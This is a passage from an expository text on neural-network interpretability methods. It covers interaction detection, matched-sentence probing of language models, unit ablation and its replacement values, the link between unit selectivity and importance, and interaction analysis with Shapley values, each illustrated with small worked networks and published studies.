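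The evidence for testing only small groups of inputs comes from ordinary software. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that nearly all failures involved between one and six factors. In multiple studies, covering every group of four to six factors found all the faults that exhaustive testing found. This is weak evidence about neural networks, because a unit that adds up hundreds of weighted inputs could easily depend on more than six. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes covering arrays as a good fit for testing neural networks that detect objects, but notes that a fault may involve more than t parameters, where t is the group size the array covers. Testers therefore typically combine the arrays with other methods such as random sampling.

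Some testers try to cover combinations of neuron activations instead of combinations of inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a tool that generates new inputs until it has covered all the combinations or runs out of resources. According to the survey, this may take a lot of computation for large models.

Another option is to assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the output as a sum of terms, one for each possible set of features. Each term changes sign whenever one of its features changes. With s equal to 1 when a feature is off and −1 when it is on, u1 becomes:

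u1 = ¼ − ¼s1 + ¼s2 − ¼s1s2

If u1 belonged to a network with 50 features, there would be 2^50 possible terms, but still only these four would be nonzero. Kang and colleagues call a function with few large terms sparse.

SPEX chooses inputs so that the terms fall into a few hundred groups, and the results give the total for each group. If one large term dominates a group, flipping selected sets of features changes the sign of the total in a pattern that identifies the features in that term. An error-correcting code determines which sets to flip, so the method tolerates some noise.

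Kang and colleagues tested this on language models by masking parts of a text and measuring how the output changed. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores, while SPEX attributes the effect to the two words together. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

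Each of these results explains the model's output on one text, not what a unit does. An experimenter could apply the same method to a unit's activation, but it would suit some units better than others. A unit that activates only when r features take particular values has 2^r terms, each with a size of 2^−r. With r = 3 there are eight terms of size 0.125, but with r = 10 there are 1,024 weak terms of about 0.001 each. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

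SPEX also needs many runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX takes about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five features among 100. That is far fewer than the 79 million possible sets of up to five, but a full table for 14 features takes only 16,384 runs, so SPEX isn't worthwhile for very small networks.

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it makes a second assumption, that when a set of features interacts strongly, smaller sets of the same features usually have strong effects too. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from two tasks. They took the strongest interactions, removed one feature at a time from each, and found that the smaller set was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX fits decision trees, which capture such nested patterns easily, to the model's outputs on randomly masked text, and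 then reads the interactions from the trees. It performs worse when the assumption fails. The odd-number unit is an extreme case because its only term, apart from a constant, contains all its features.

| Design | Runs | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single toggles from one baseline | 51 for 50 features | Features that matter at that baseline | Features that matter only at other baselines |
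| Single toggles from ten random baselines | 510 for 50 features | Features that often matter, and whether their effects vary | Which features interact, and rules with many conditions |
| Random inputs that cover every triple | 113 for 50 features | Any unit with a single set of up to three conditions | Which features triggered the unit, and some units with more conditions |
| SPEX | About 20,000 for 100 features | A few strong interactions | Effects spread over many weak interactions |
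| ProxySPEX | About 2,000 for 100 features | Strong interactions that come with smaller ones | Strong interactions that stand alone |

### Matched sentences

Text doesn't divide neatly into on/off features. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 3 × 10^23 sequences of five words, and nearly all of them are nonsense. An experimenter also can't switch on "plural" without changing a word, which may change the sentence's length or how common its words are.

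Researchers write pairs of sentences that differ in one property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural ("The boy greets the guy" and "The boys greet the guy"). They repeat the comparison with many words so that differences specific to one noun or verb average out. A unit that consistently responds differently to the two versions probably responds to the property.

An early example is *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019), which studied a network of 1,300 units trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time while keeping a running memory. LSTMs were common in language modelling before transformers.

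Lakretz and colleagues wanted to know how the network chose between verb forms such as "greets" and "greet". They built sentences from seven templates, with 600 sentences for each condition. Some templates put a second noun between the subject and the verb, as in "the boy near the car greets the guy". In most of those, they made each noun singular or plural independently, which gave a complete table of the four combinations.

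The combinations in which the nouns differ in number are essential. In "the boys near the cars", a unit that tracks the subject and a unit that tracks the latest noun should both register a plural. In "the boys near the car", the first should register a plural and the second a singular. Lakretz and colleagues found both types. Units 776 and 988 kept the subject's number until the verb, while ten others held the number of the latest noun.

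The researchers had found units 776 and 988 by setting each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. The results below are for the template "the boy near the car greets the guy", where guessing would give 50% accuracy. A dash marks a drop of less than 10%.

| Subject and second noun | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
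| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| Plural, plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |

Unit 776 matters only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. An experimenter who tested only sentences with two singular nouns would have concluded that neither unit mattered. Natural text would have been misleading too. On sentences from an existing test set, removing unit 776 cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Lakretz and colleagues took this as evidence that carefully constructed sentences are valuable.

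Sentences can also vary in structure. In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), Lakretz and colleagues identified another unit, 1150, whose activity rose between the subject and its verb and dropped sharply afterwards. This pattern held consistently across different constructions. The weights suggest that unit 1150 helps control memory, since it has unusually strong connections to the parts of units 776 and 988 that determine when they keep or replace their contents.

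Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach on a much larger scale in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They studied seven transformer models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using 67 grammatical phenomena with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The two sentences in each pair differed minimally, and only one was grammatical.

For each phenomenon, they selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most in size between the two versions. To check that the selection was not due to chance, they repeated it on each half of the pairs. The two selections shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they randomly relabelled grammatical sentences as "ungrammatical", the overlap was only 1.03%.

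Zeroing the selected units reduced accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for the same number of random units. The reduction ranged from 0.76% in DeepSeek's model to 20.91% in Google's Gemma. Losses were not larger for phenomena with more consistent units, so a reliable response again did not predict a large contribution.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the units selected for different phenomena. In their English data, the three types of agreement (subject-verb, determiner-noun, and pronoun-antecedent) shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

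These findings are less specific than those from the LSTM, where Lakretz and colleagues identified two units. In Gemma, 1% is 870 units. Comparing correct with incorrect sentences also shows which units react to an error, but not whether a particular unit represents singular or plural.

### Reading rules from the weights

Reading the weights avoids the problem of choosing inputs. The weighted sum of a first-layer ReLU unit is largest when every feature with a positive weight is on and the rest are off. If that sum is zero or less, the unit can't fire on any 0/1 input, so this check finds dead units immediately, however many features there are. Reading the weights is harder in later layers because a unit's inputs depend on the units before it.

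For the 16-input network described earlier, Adler and colleagues recovered pairs by comparing the absolute weights of every two inputs, which takes 120 comparisons instead of 65,536 runs. The comparison works even when pairs share some units. For example, inputs 9 and 13 share units 0, 6, 8 and 14, and inputs 5 and 12 share units 6, 8, 9, 10 and 15. Units 6 and 8 can't distinguish these pairs because they appear in both sets, but the full sets differ.

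The method uses absolute values because the two members of a pair can have weights with opposite signs, which would otherwise make the members look different. Their weights are nearly identical in units that raise the output, but tend to have opposite signs in units that lower it. A unit with opposite signs fires when one member is on without the other, which provides evidence against the pair.

The method's success held across ten random formulas for each of several network sizes, given enough training data.

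Adler and colleagues also trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units on formulas with up to 64 clauses of four features each. A full table for 32 inputs has 4.3 billion rows. In these networks they counted sign patterns in the weights, and the patterns their theory predicts appeared much more often than expected by chance. Training errors began to accumulate once there were about as many clauses as hidden units. They attribute this to a limit on how many overlapping sets of units can fit in one layer.

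Nearly all of this work is on networks with one hidden layer that compute logical formulas, and on a simple one-dimensional vision task. Adler and colleagues call their attempts to add a layer preliminary.

When the method suggests a rule, a few runs can test it. For eight proposed pairs, trying all four settings of each pair while holding the other inputs fixed takes at most 32 runs. Repeating the test with several settings of those other inputs would show whether an input outside the pair also matters.

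## Removing units one at a time

Removing units one at a time measures each unit's single effect, which is the drop in performance when the network runs without that unit. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the intact network on a set of test inputs and record how well it does.
2. Overwrite one unit's activation with a replacement value on every test input, and run the network again.
3. Record the difference in performance.
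4. Restore the unit and repeat with the next one.

Testing a network with 20 units takes 21 passes over the test inputs, one with the network intact and one with each unit removed. The experiment therefore stays practical well beyond the size at which a full response table becomes impossible. The experimenter has to choose a measure of damage, a set of test inputs and a value to replace the removed unit's output. Each choice can change which units appear to matter.

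### Ablating the three-input network

In the three-input network, u1 is active for "x1 and not x2" and u3 for "x1 and x2". Their sum is the output y, which equals x1. Unit u2 copies x3 and has no connection to the output. Setting units to zero on all eight rows gives these results:

| Units set to zero | Rows that become wrong | Rows correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 of 8 |
| u1 | 100, 101 | 6 of 8 |
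| u2 | None | 8 of 8 |
| u3 | 110, 111 | 6 of 8 |
| u1 and u3 | 100, 101, 110, 111 | 4 of 8 |

Removing u1 or u3 alone affects two rows, and removing both affects four, so the effects add and the interaction is zero. Single removals work well here because the two units are active on different rows and the output adds them up. With both units removed, the network always outputs 0, which is correct whenever x1 is 0, so its correct answers on those rows don't mean it has kept half its ability.

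Removing u2 costs nothing, although u2 has the simplest response of the three.

These results depend on the test inputs. If x2 is 0 in all of them, u3 is never active and looks as useless as u2, while removing u1 makes half the answers wrong. If x2 is 1 in all of them, u1 looks useless instead. If x1 is 1 in half of the inputs and x2 is 1 in 10% of them, independently, removing u1 causes errors on 45% of inputs and removing u3 on only 5%, even though the two units do equivalent jobs.

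The effect of removing a unit also depends on the measure of performance, which can be agreement with the correct answers or agreement with the intact network. Removing a unit that causes mistakes increases agreement with the correct answers but reduces agreement with the intact network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) score the two separately in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a language model responsible for a task. They recommend using agreement with the correct answers to find parts that help with the task, and agreement with the intact network to explain everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

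### Choosing the replacement value

u1 averages 0.25 over the eight rows. The table below compares four replacements for u1. An output counts as correct if it rounds to the right answer.

| Value put in place of u1 | Rows correct | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Its mean, 0.25 | 6 of 8 | 0.1875 | 0.375 |
| Its value on a random row | 5 of 8 on average | 0.375 | 0.375 |
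| Its value with x1 flipped | 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we replace the unit's output with zero, two of the eight rows are off by 1 and the rest are exact, so the mean squared error is 2 / 8 = 0.25. If we replace it with its mean, two rows are off by 0.75 and six by 0.25, so the mean squared error is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. The mean looks less damaging than zero by this measure because squaring gives large errors more weight. The order reverses under mean absolute error, which is 0.25 for zero and 0.375 for the mean.

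Values from random rows do more damage because they can insert false information. If u1 is set to 1 on row 000, the output is 1, as it is on row 100. On row 110, the same replacement makes u1 and u3 both 1, which never happens in the intact network, and the output is 2.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this kind of damage "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of the information the unit carried. They argue that a measure of importance should capture only deletion. Setting a unit to zero can also cause spoofing, since zeroing u1 on row 100 leaves u1 and u3 with the same values they have on row 000.

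Any unit can be set to zero on any task, but some units are never near zero in normal use. Suppose a unit's activation v is always 9 or 11, and a later unit computes ReLU(12 − v), which is therefore always 3 or 1. Replacing v with its mean of 10 gives 2, which is between the later unit's usual values, but replacing v with zero gives 12, four times its usual maximum. The rest of the network was not trained to handle such a value, so the measured damage includes any effects the abnormal value has on later computation.

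The same can happen in transformers, whose components all read from and write to a shared stream of values. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can therefore disturb later components that are relevant. In the paper's experiments, zero ablation required keeping more of the model to maintain good performance.

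Setting units to zero isn't always more damaging than setting them to their mean, however. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed growing sets of units from image classifiers and found zero significantly less damaging than the mean. A likely reason is that ReLU units often output zero anyway. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) also reports more stable results with zero in reward models, which score the answers of other language models. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) defends zero as a deliberately aggressive test of switching off a group of attention heads completely. It treats a large drop in performance as evidence that the model depends on those heads, but not as a faithful estimate of their normal effect.

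*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* points out that replacing a unit's value with its mean, or with its value on another input, deletes only the information that varies across the test inputs and keeps what is constant. In the example above, the mean keeps the 10 and deletes the difference between 9 and 11. If all the test sentences have the same form, the experimenter can isolate what differs between them and ignore generic grammar processing. The result also depends on which sentences go into the average.

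Neither choice guarantees a normal state. For example, u1 is never 0.25 on 0/1 inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* notes that a neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so nearly any replacement creates a combination of values the network would never produce.

Activation patching from a closely matched input reduces such conflicts because the two inputs share most of their words. But someone has to design suitable matched inputs for every task, and some tasks may not have any. The patched value can also cause errors. In the table, flipping x1 gives u1 the wrong value on four rows, twice as many as setting u1 to zero does. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) found the same ordering in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, where patching reduced accuracy more than setting units to zero or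 to their mean did.

### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's proposal is to search for the replacement that hurts the network least, which they call optimal ablation. If L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's, the replacement is:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L over the test inputs

No other replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on this measure. The damage from a random replacement is the average of the damage from each value it might take, so it can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. For u1, the mean squared error with a constant a is 0.1875 + (a − 0.25)², so the best constant is the mean, 0.25. The value from a random row is 0 three times in four, with an error of 0.25, and 1 otherwise, with an error of 0.75. The average error is 0.375, as in the table. If L were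 the absolute error, the best constant would be 0.

In larger networks there is no exact formula for a*, so Li and Janson started from the mean and improved it by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks. They tested the result on attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons) in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary. For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a value from a random input and 33.0% as much as the mean.

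The constant a* does not depend on the current input, so it deletes as much information as the other three replacements do. Li and Janson conclude that any extra damage from the others must come from spoofing, which would then make up most of what researchers had been measuring. They acknowledge that a* may spoof a little too, since every possible value might convey some information to later units. Their ranking of components also correlated better with the ranking from patching matched inputs (0.907) than the rankings from the mean (0.825) or zero (0.590) did.

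Optimal ablation has had a mixed record since then. Mueller and colleagues used optimal constants, means and patching to find circuits, with the same fast search method for each. On the John-and-Mary task in GPT-2, the circuits' distance from the intact model was 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with patching, where 0 is best. They expected patching to do best because the evaluation also used patching. On a model built to contain a known circuit, where a perfect score is 1, optimal constants scored 0.77, means 0.78 and patching 0.73.

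Li and Janson's method learns the constants and the circuit together, but Mueller and colleagues learned the constants separately to save computing time, so they didn't fully test it. They also report that optimal ablation becomes impractically slow as models grow. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) avoids searching for the constant by approximating the loss as a quadratic function of it. The best constant is then a weighted mean of the unit's activations minus a correction, and the remaining damage is used to choose which units to prune.

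Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make a different criticism in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, which is that the usual replacements remove uncontrolled amounts of signal. They pair inputs that have opposite answers and measure how far a replacement moves a unit towards its value on the partner input. Rows 100 and 000 of the three-input network form such a pair. Zeroing u1 moves it all the way to its partner value on row 100 and not at all on row 000. Replacing it with its mean moves it three-quarters of the way on row 100 and a quarter on row 000. Reporting a single effect averages over these very different disturbances. Ahmad and colleagues instead set the fraction themselves and measure the effect at several fractions.

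The conclusion of a removal experiment can depend on the replacement value. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits performed slightly better on the band of inputs that they came from, but only when the replacement values came from other inputs. The advantage vanished when the replacement was zero and wasn't statistically significant when it was the mean. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes circuits that patching found in three language models for a task called "docstring". With means as replacements, two of the circuits scored 0.00 and the third still scored 0.92. The problem seems to grow with the number of connections replaced, so it should be milder for single units, but it's still worth repeating a removal experiment with a second replacement value, which only doubles the computation.

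### Selective units and important units

In the late 2010s, researchers began to test whether a trained network's selective units, those with a clean response like u2's, were more important than its other units.

The experiment behind the earlier claim about "cat neurons" used three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the CIFAR-10 photographs and a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Morcos and colleagues gave each unit a score for class selectivity:

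selectivity = (highest class average − average for all other classes) / (highest class average + average for all other classes)

A unit's selectivity is 1 if it is active for only one class and 0 if its average activation is the same for every class. The experiment zeroed each unit in turn and measured how much the network's loss rose on test images. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had little effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to raise the loss less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units also did no more damage than removing others.

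Morcos and colleagues noted that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low selectivity score. They repeated the analysis with a measure that gives such units higher scores and got similar results. They did not test selectivity for features other than classes. In the three-input network, for example, u2 detects x3 perfectly but scores 0 if we treat y = 0 and y = 1 as the classes. The two useful units, u1 and u3, score 1.

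In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019), Meyes, Lu and colleagues used a network small enough to examine unit by unit. It had 784 inputs and hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and it classified handwritten digits with 94.64% accuracy. They removed each unit in the first hidden layer by setting its incoming weights to zero, which silenced the unit because the network had no biases.

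| Unit removed | Drop in overall accuracy (percentage points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Losses of more than 80 points on 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | A gain of 5.7 points on 5 |
| 20 | 14.6 | Losses mainly on 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Losses almost entirely on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe because it matters mostly for one digit, but removing it does far less overall damage than removing unit 12. The network recognized 5s better without unit 3, which suggested to Meyes and colleagues that training had left some 5s misclassified in order to get more of the other digits right.

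The more a unit's incoming weights had changed from their random starting values, the more removing it tended to hurt performance, so the size of the change was a rough indicator of the unit's importance. Removing units 6, 11, 13 and 18 had little effect, and the distribution of their weights had hardly changed. The relationship held on average across 20 further networks with different starting weights.

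Later work suggested that a unit's selectivity matters in combination with its activity. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity and average activity, with equal numbers in each cell. They zeroed the units in one cell at a time and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of classes.

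Removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage in all four networks. In AlexNet and VGG16, few other cells mattered. Removing this cell from one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average, while the effect on "junco", a bird, did not exceed 60 places in any layer. Hayne and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found weak correlations because they averaged over selective units with high and low activity.

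Simple classifiers trained to identify an image's class from a single unit's activations did well on units that were selective for the class, and also on units that responded more to other classes. Removing the second kind had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class, so the network didn't depend on the class information in those units.

All these experiments removed units from trained networks, so they couldn't show whether a network needs selective units to learn. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impaired them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity appears to matter during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data.

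Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculated how much each hidden unit in the image classifier ResNet-50 raised or lowered the score of the network's top answer, for 50,000 images. The calculation uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with the unit's activation. The contributions were concentrated in fewer units than the activations were. ReLU activations can't be negative but contributions can, so activations alone don't show whether a highly active unit is raising or lowering the score.

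Melander and colleagues then used a second network to find groups of channels that contributed together (a channel applies the same detector across the whole image). Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, disabling the target class took fewer removals when channels were chosen by their contributions than by their activations. This is consistent with activity alone being a poor guide to importance, though the experiment again removed groups rather than single units.

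### The microprocessor experiment

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried removing one unit at a time from the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers already understand completely. The Apple I and the Commodore 64 used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical one. Other researchers had photographed the 6502 under a microscope, traced all 3,510 transistors and their connections, and built a simulator accurate enough to run games.

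Jonas and Kording treated the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's behaviours. They removed every transistor, one at a time, and checked whether each game still started.

| Result of removing the transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| No game starts | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| Some games start and others don't | 385 | 11.0% |

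Some of the 385 transistors stopped only one game when removed, but the chip has no parts devoted to particular games. Its transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next. Removing it would stop a game whose opening instructions depend on that carry, but not a game that doesn't need it until later. So it would be wrong to follow the usual logic of removal experiments and call a transistor that stops only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor". The other two games tested didn't need it, but a fourth might.

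The other rows of the table are just as easy to overinterpret. If removing a transistor is harmless, we know only that the three games can start without it. They might still fail later, and other programs might need it. When the removal is fatal, we know that the games need the transistor but not what it does.

Jonas and Kording suggest that removals would have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation, such as the same sum at every step. Lakretz and colleagues came close to this in a language model by using sentences that tested only whether the verb agreed with its subject.

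One objection is that a processor is a poor stand-in for a brain or a trained network. Engineers build processors from general-purpose parts, while training could produce units that serve only one task. Brains are also noisy and redundant, and they can reorganise after damage. Jonas and Kording accept that the differences are large, and that a mammal's brain has far more functional specialisation than the chip. They reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, since it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows any manipulation. The objection is a good reason not to expect the same percentages in a neural network, but it doesn't justify concluding that a part is for a task because only that task fails when the part is removed.

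Language models seem to have some specialised parts, though this depends on the size of the parts examined. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found circuits for six tasks in several models and compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Many of these parts resemble the transistors that every game needs, in that several tasks depend on them. The circuits were still important, since for most tasks removing them did more damage than removing the same number and type of randomly chosen parts.

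When the circuits were made up of individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance on that task far more than removing another task's circuit. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions whether they replaced the neurons' values with zero or with the mean. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* reports that removing a domain's own neurons hurt performance in that domain more than removing other domains' neurons, whether the replacement was zero, the mean or a patched value. Both studies removed many neurons together, so they provide evidence that groups of neurons are specialised, but they don't show that any one neuron in a group is specialised or necessary. Removing a single neuron may have little effect because another unit compensates for it.

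## How interacting units make single removals mislead

When two units can take over from each other, removing either one alone may leave the output intact, although removing both would ruin it. To detect this, the experimenter has to remove both units together and compare the damage with what they would expect from the single removals.

Let E(i) be the single effect of unit i, and E(ij) the joint effect of removing i and j together. The interaction of the two units is:

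I = E(ij) − E(i) − E(j)

If I is zero, the effects add, as they did for u1 and u3 in the three-input network. Otherwise, the effect of removing one unit depends on whether the other is still there. Once i is gone, removing j has an effect of E(ij) − E(i), which equals E(j) + I. So I is the amount by which removing i changes the effect of removing j, and vice versa.

### Backup, mutual need and suppression

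Three constructed networks show how this works. Each has two units and one input, x = 1, and outputs 1 when intact. Removing a unit means setting it to zero and letting the rest of the network recompute.

In the backup network, b takes over when p is missing:

p = ReLU(x)

b = ReLU(x − p)

y = p + b

With both units present, p is 1 and holds b at 0. Removing b changes nothing because b is already 0. Removing p lets b rise to 1, so the output is still 1. Only removing both brings the output to 0. Both single effects are 0, the joint effect is 1, and I is +1. Anyone who tested only single removals would conclude that neither unit matters. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing a group of primary and backup heads together did almost twice as much damage as their single effects predicted.

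In the mutual-need network, the output requires both units:

e = x

f = x

y = ReLU(e + f − 1)

Removing e leaves ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and removing f or both units also gives 0. Each single effect is 1, the joint effect is 1, and I is −1. Adding the single effects gives a total drop of 2, although the intact network's output is only 1.

In the suppression network, c would lower the output if d did not cancel it:

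c = x

d = x

y = 1 − ReLU(c − d)

Removing d leaves nothing to cancel c, so the output falls to 1 − ReLU(1) = 0. Removing c leaves the output unchanged at 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1, and so does removing both. The single effects are 0 for c and 1 for d, and the joint effect is 0, so I is −1. Single removals make d look essential, even though removing it changes the output only when c is present.

| Pair | Remove one | Remove the other | Remove both | I |
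|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (p, b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Mutual need (e, f) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Suppression (c, d) | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

### What the sign of an interaction leaves open

Mutual need and suppression both have an interaction of −1, so the sign alone doesn't distinguish them. The order of removal helps, because removing e after f lowers the output no further, while removing c after d fully restores it.

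Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, define an interaction with the same formula and sign as I, but for activation patching instead of ablation. They patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences like the one about John and Mary, using activations from sentences in which no name was repeated. Patching the 26 heads of a known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75 on average, and patching the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 lowered it by only 3.68, so the interaction between the two groups was about −2.5. The other heads helped while the circuit was intact, but pushed the model towards the wrong name once the circuit was patched. This resembles suppression more than mutual dependence, because patching the other heads undid some of the damage from patching the circuit.

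Even the full set of single and joint effects can fit more than one mechanism. Suppose p and q are both 1 and the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q), so that either unit is enough. Removing p, q or both has effects of 0, 0 and 1 respectively, as for the backup pair, but here both units are always active and neither takes over from the other. In a chain where x feeds g, g feeds h and h feeds the output, removing g, h or both has an effect of 1, as for the mutual-need pair. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured 36 pairs of heads in GPT-2 in which one head relies on information from the other, and all the interactions were negative.

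Recording the other units' activations during each removal can distinguish these cases. When p is missing, a true backup rises from 0 to 1, while a duplicate stays at 1. When g is missing from the chain, h falls to 0, but when e is missing from the mutual-need network, f stays at 1. Recording takes no extra runs, since the network computes these activations anyway.

The choice of output measure can also create an interaction. Suppose two units each add 0.5 to an output of 1. The effects of removing the first unit, the second unit and both are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so I is zero. If the experimenter instead records only whether the answer is right, and any output above 0.4 counts as right, the effects become 0, 0 and 1, and the units look like backups for each other. If the output has to be above 0.6, the effects become 1, 1 and 1, and the units look as though they need each other. It's worth measuring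 interactions on a continuous output, such as the logit difference, before interpreting interactions in accuracy.

Authors also disagree about signs and labels. If we apply the earlier formula for the interaction of two input features to units, with 1 for intact and 0 for removed, it gives −I. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, subtracts in the same order as the formula for I but interprets a negative result as redundancy, because the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the single effects. By that rule the mutual-need pair is redundant and the backup pair isn't, the opposite of what most readers would expect. Reporting all the single and joint effects avoids the confusion.

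### Three or more units

The joint effect of any set of units is the sum of the interactions of all its subsets, where the "interaction" of a single unit is just its single effect. For three units:

E(ijk) = E(i) + E(j) + E(k) + I(ij) + I(ik) + I(jk) + I(ijk)

The three-way interaction I(ijk) is the part of the joint effect that the single effects and the pairwise interactions don't account for. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove the general version for patching.

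The table below applies the formula to two three-unit networks, each with an intact output of 1. One network keeps that output as long as any one unit remains, while the other produces it only when all three are present.

| | Any one unit is enough | All three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Each single effect | 0 | 1 |
| Each pair interaction | 0 | −1 |
| Three-way interaction | +1 | +1 |
| Joint effect of all three | 1 | 1 |

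In the network where one unit is enough, an experimenter could remove each unit alone and each pair together without seeing any damage. The three-way interaction is +1 in both networks, so a positive value does not suggest backup here, although it did for pairs.

Testing every pair of units takes little compute in a small network. Twenty units form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but 1,048,575 non-empty sets in total. The number of interactions to interpret grows just as fast, so researchers usually want a shorter summary even when there is enough compute to test every set.

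### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, summarises a unit's contribution in one number. Start with all the units removed, put them back one at a time in some order, and note how much the output rises when unit i returns. The Shapley value of i is the average of that rise over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the units in S are intact, and there are n units:

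φ(i) = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of v(S and i) − v(S)

Here S is the set of units that came back before i. Two units have only two orders:

| Order of return | Output with none, one and both | Change from each unit |
|---|---|---|
| p, then b | 0, 1, 1 | p +1, b 0 |
| b, then p | 0, 1, 1 | b +1, p 0 |
| c, then d | 1, 0, 1 | c −1, d +1 |
| d, then c | 1, 1, 1 | d 0, c 0 |

Averaging over the two orders gives p and b 0.5 each, so the backup pair gets credit that single removals did not give it. Unit c gets −0.5 and d gets +0.5. The negative value for c shows that c can do harm, even though removing it alone changes nothing.

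The values add up to the difference between the intact output and the output with every unit removed. That difference is 1 for the backup pair and 0 for the suppression pair. Interchangeable units get equal values, and a unit that never changes the output gets zero. If the experimenter adds two output measures, each unit's values for them add as well. According to *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025), no other way of dividing up the output has all four properties.

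The Shapley value also has a simple relation to the interactions. Each interaction is split equally among the units involved:

φ(i) = E(i) + ½ × (sum of i's pair interactions) + ⅓ × (sum of its three-way interactions) + …

The Shapley value is 0 + ½ = 0.5 for p and 0 − ½ = −0.5 for c. When a unit has no interactions, its Shapley value equals its single effect.

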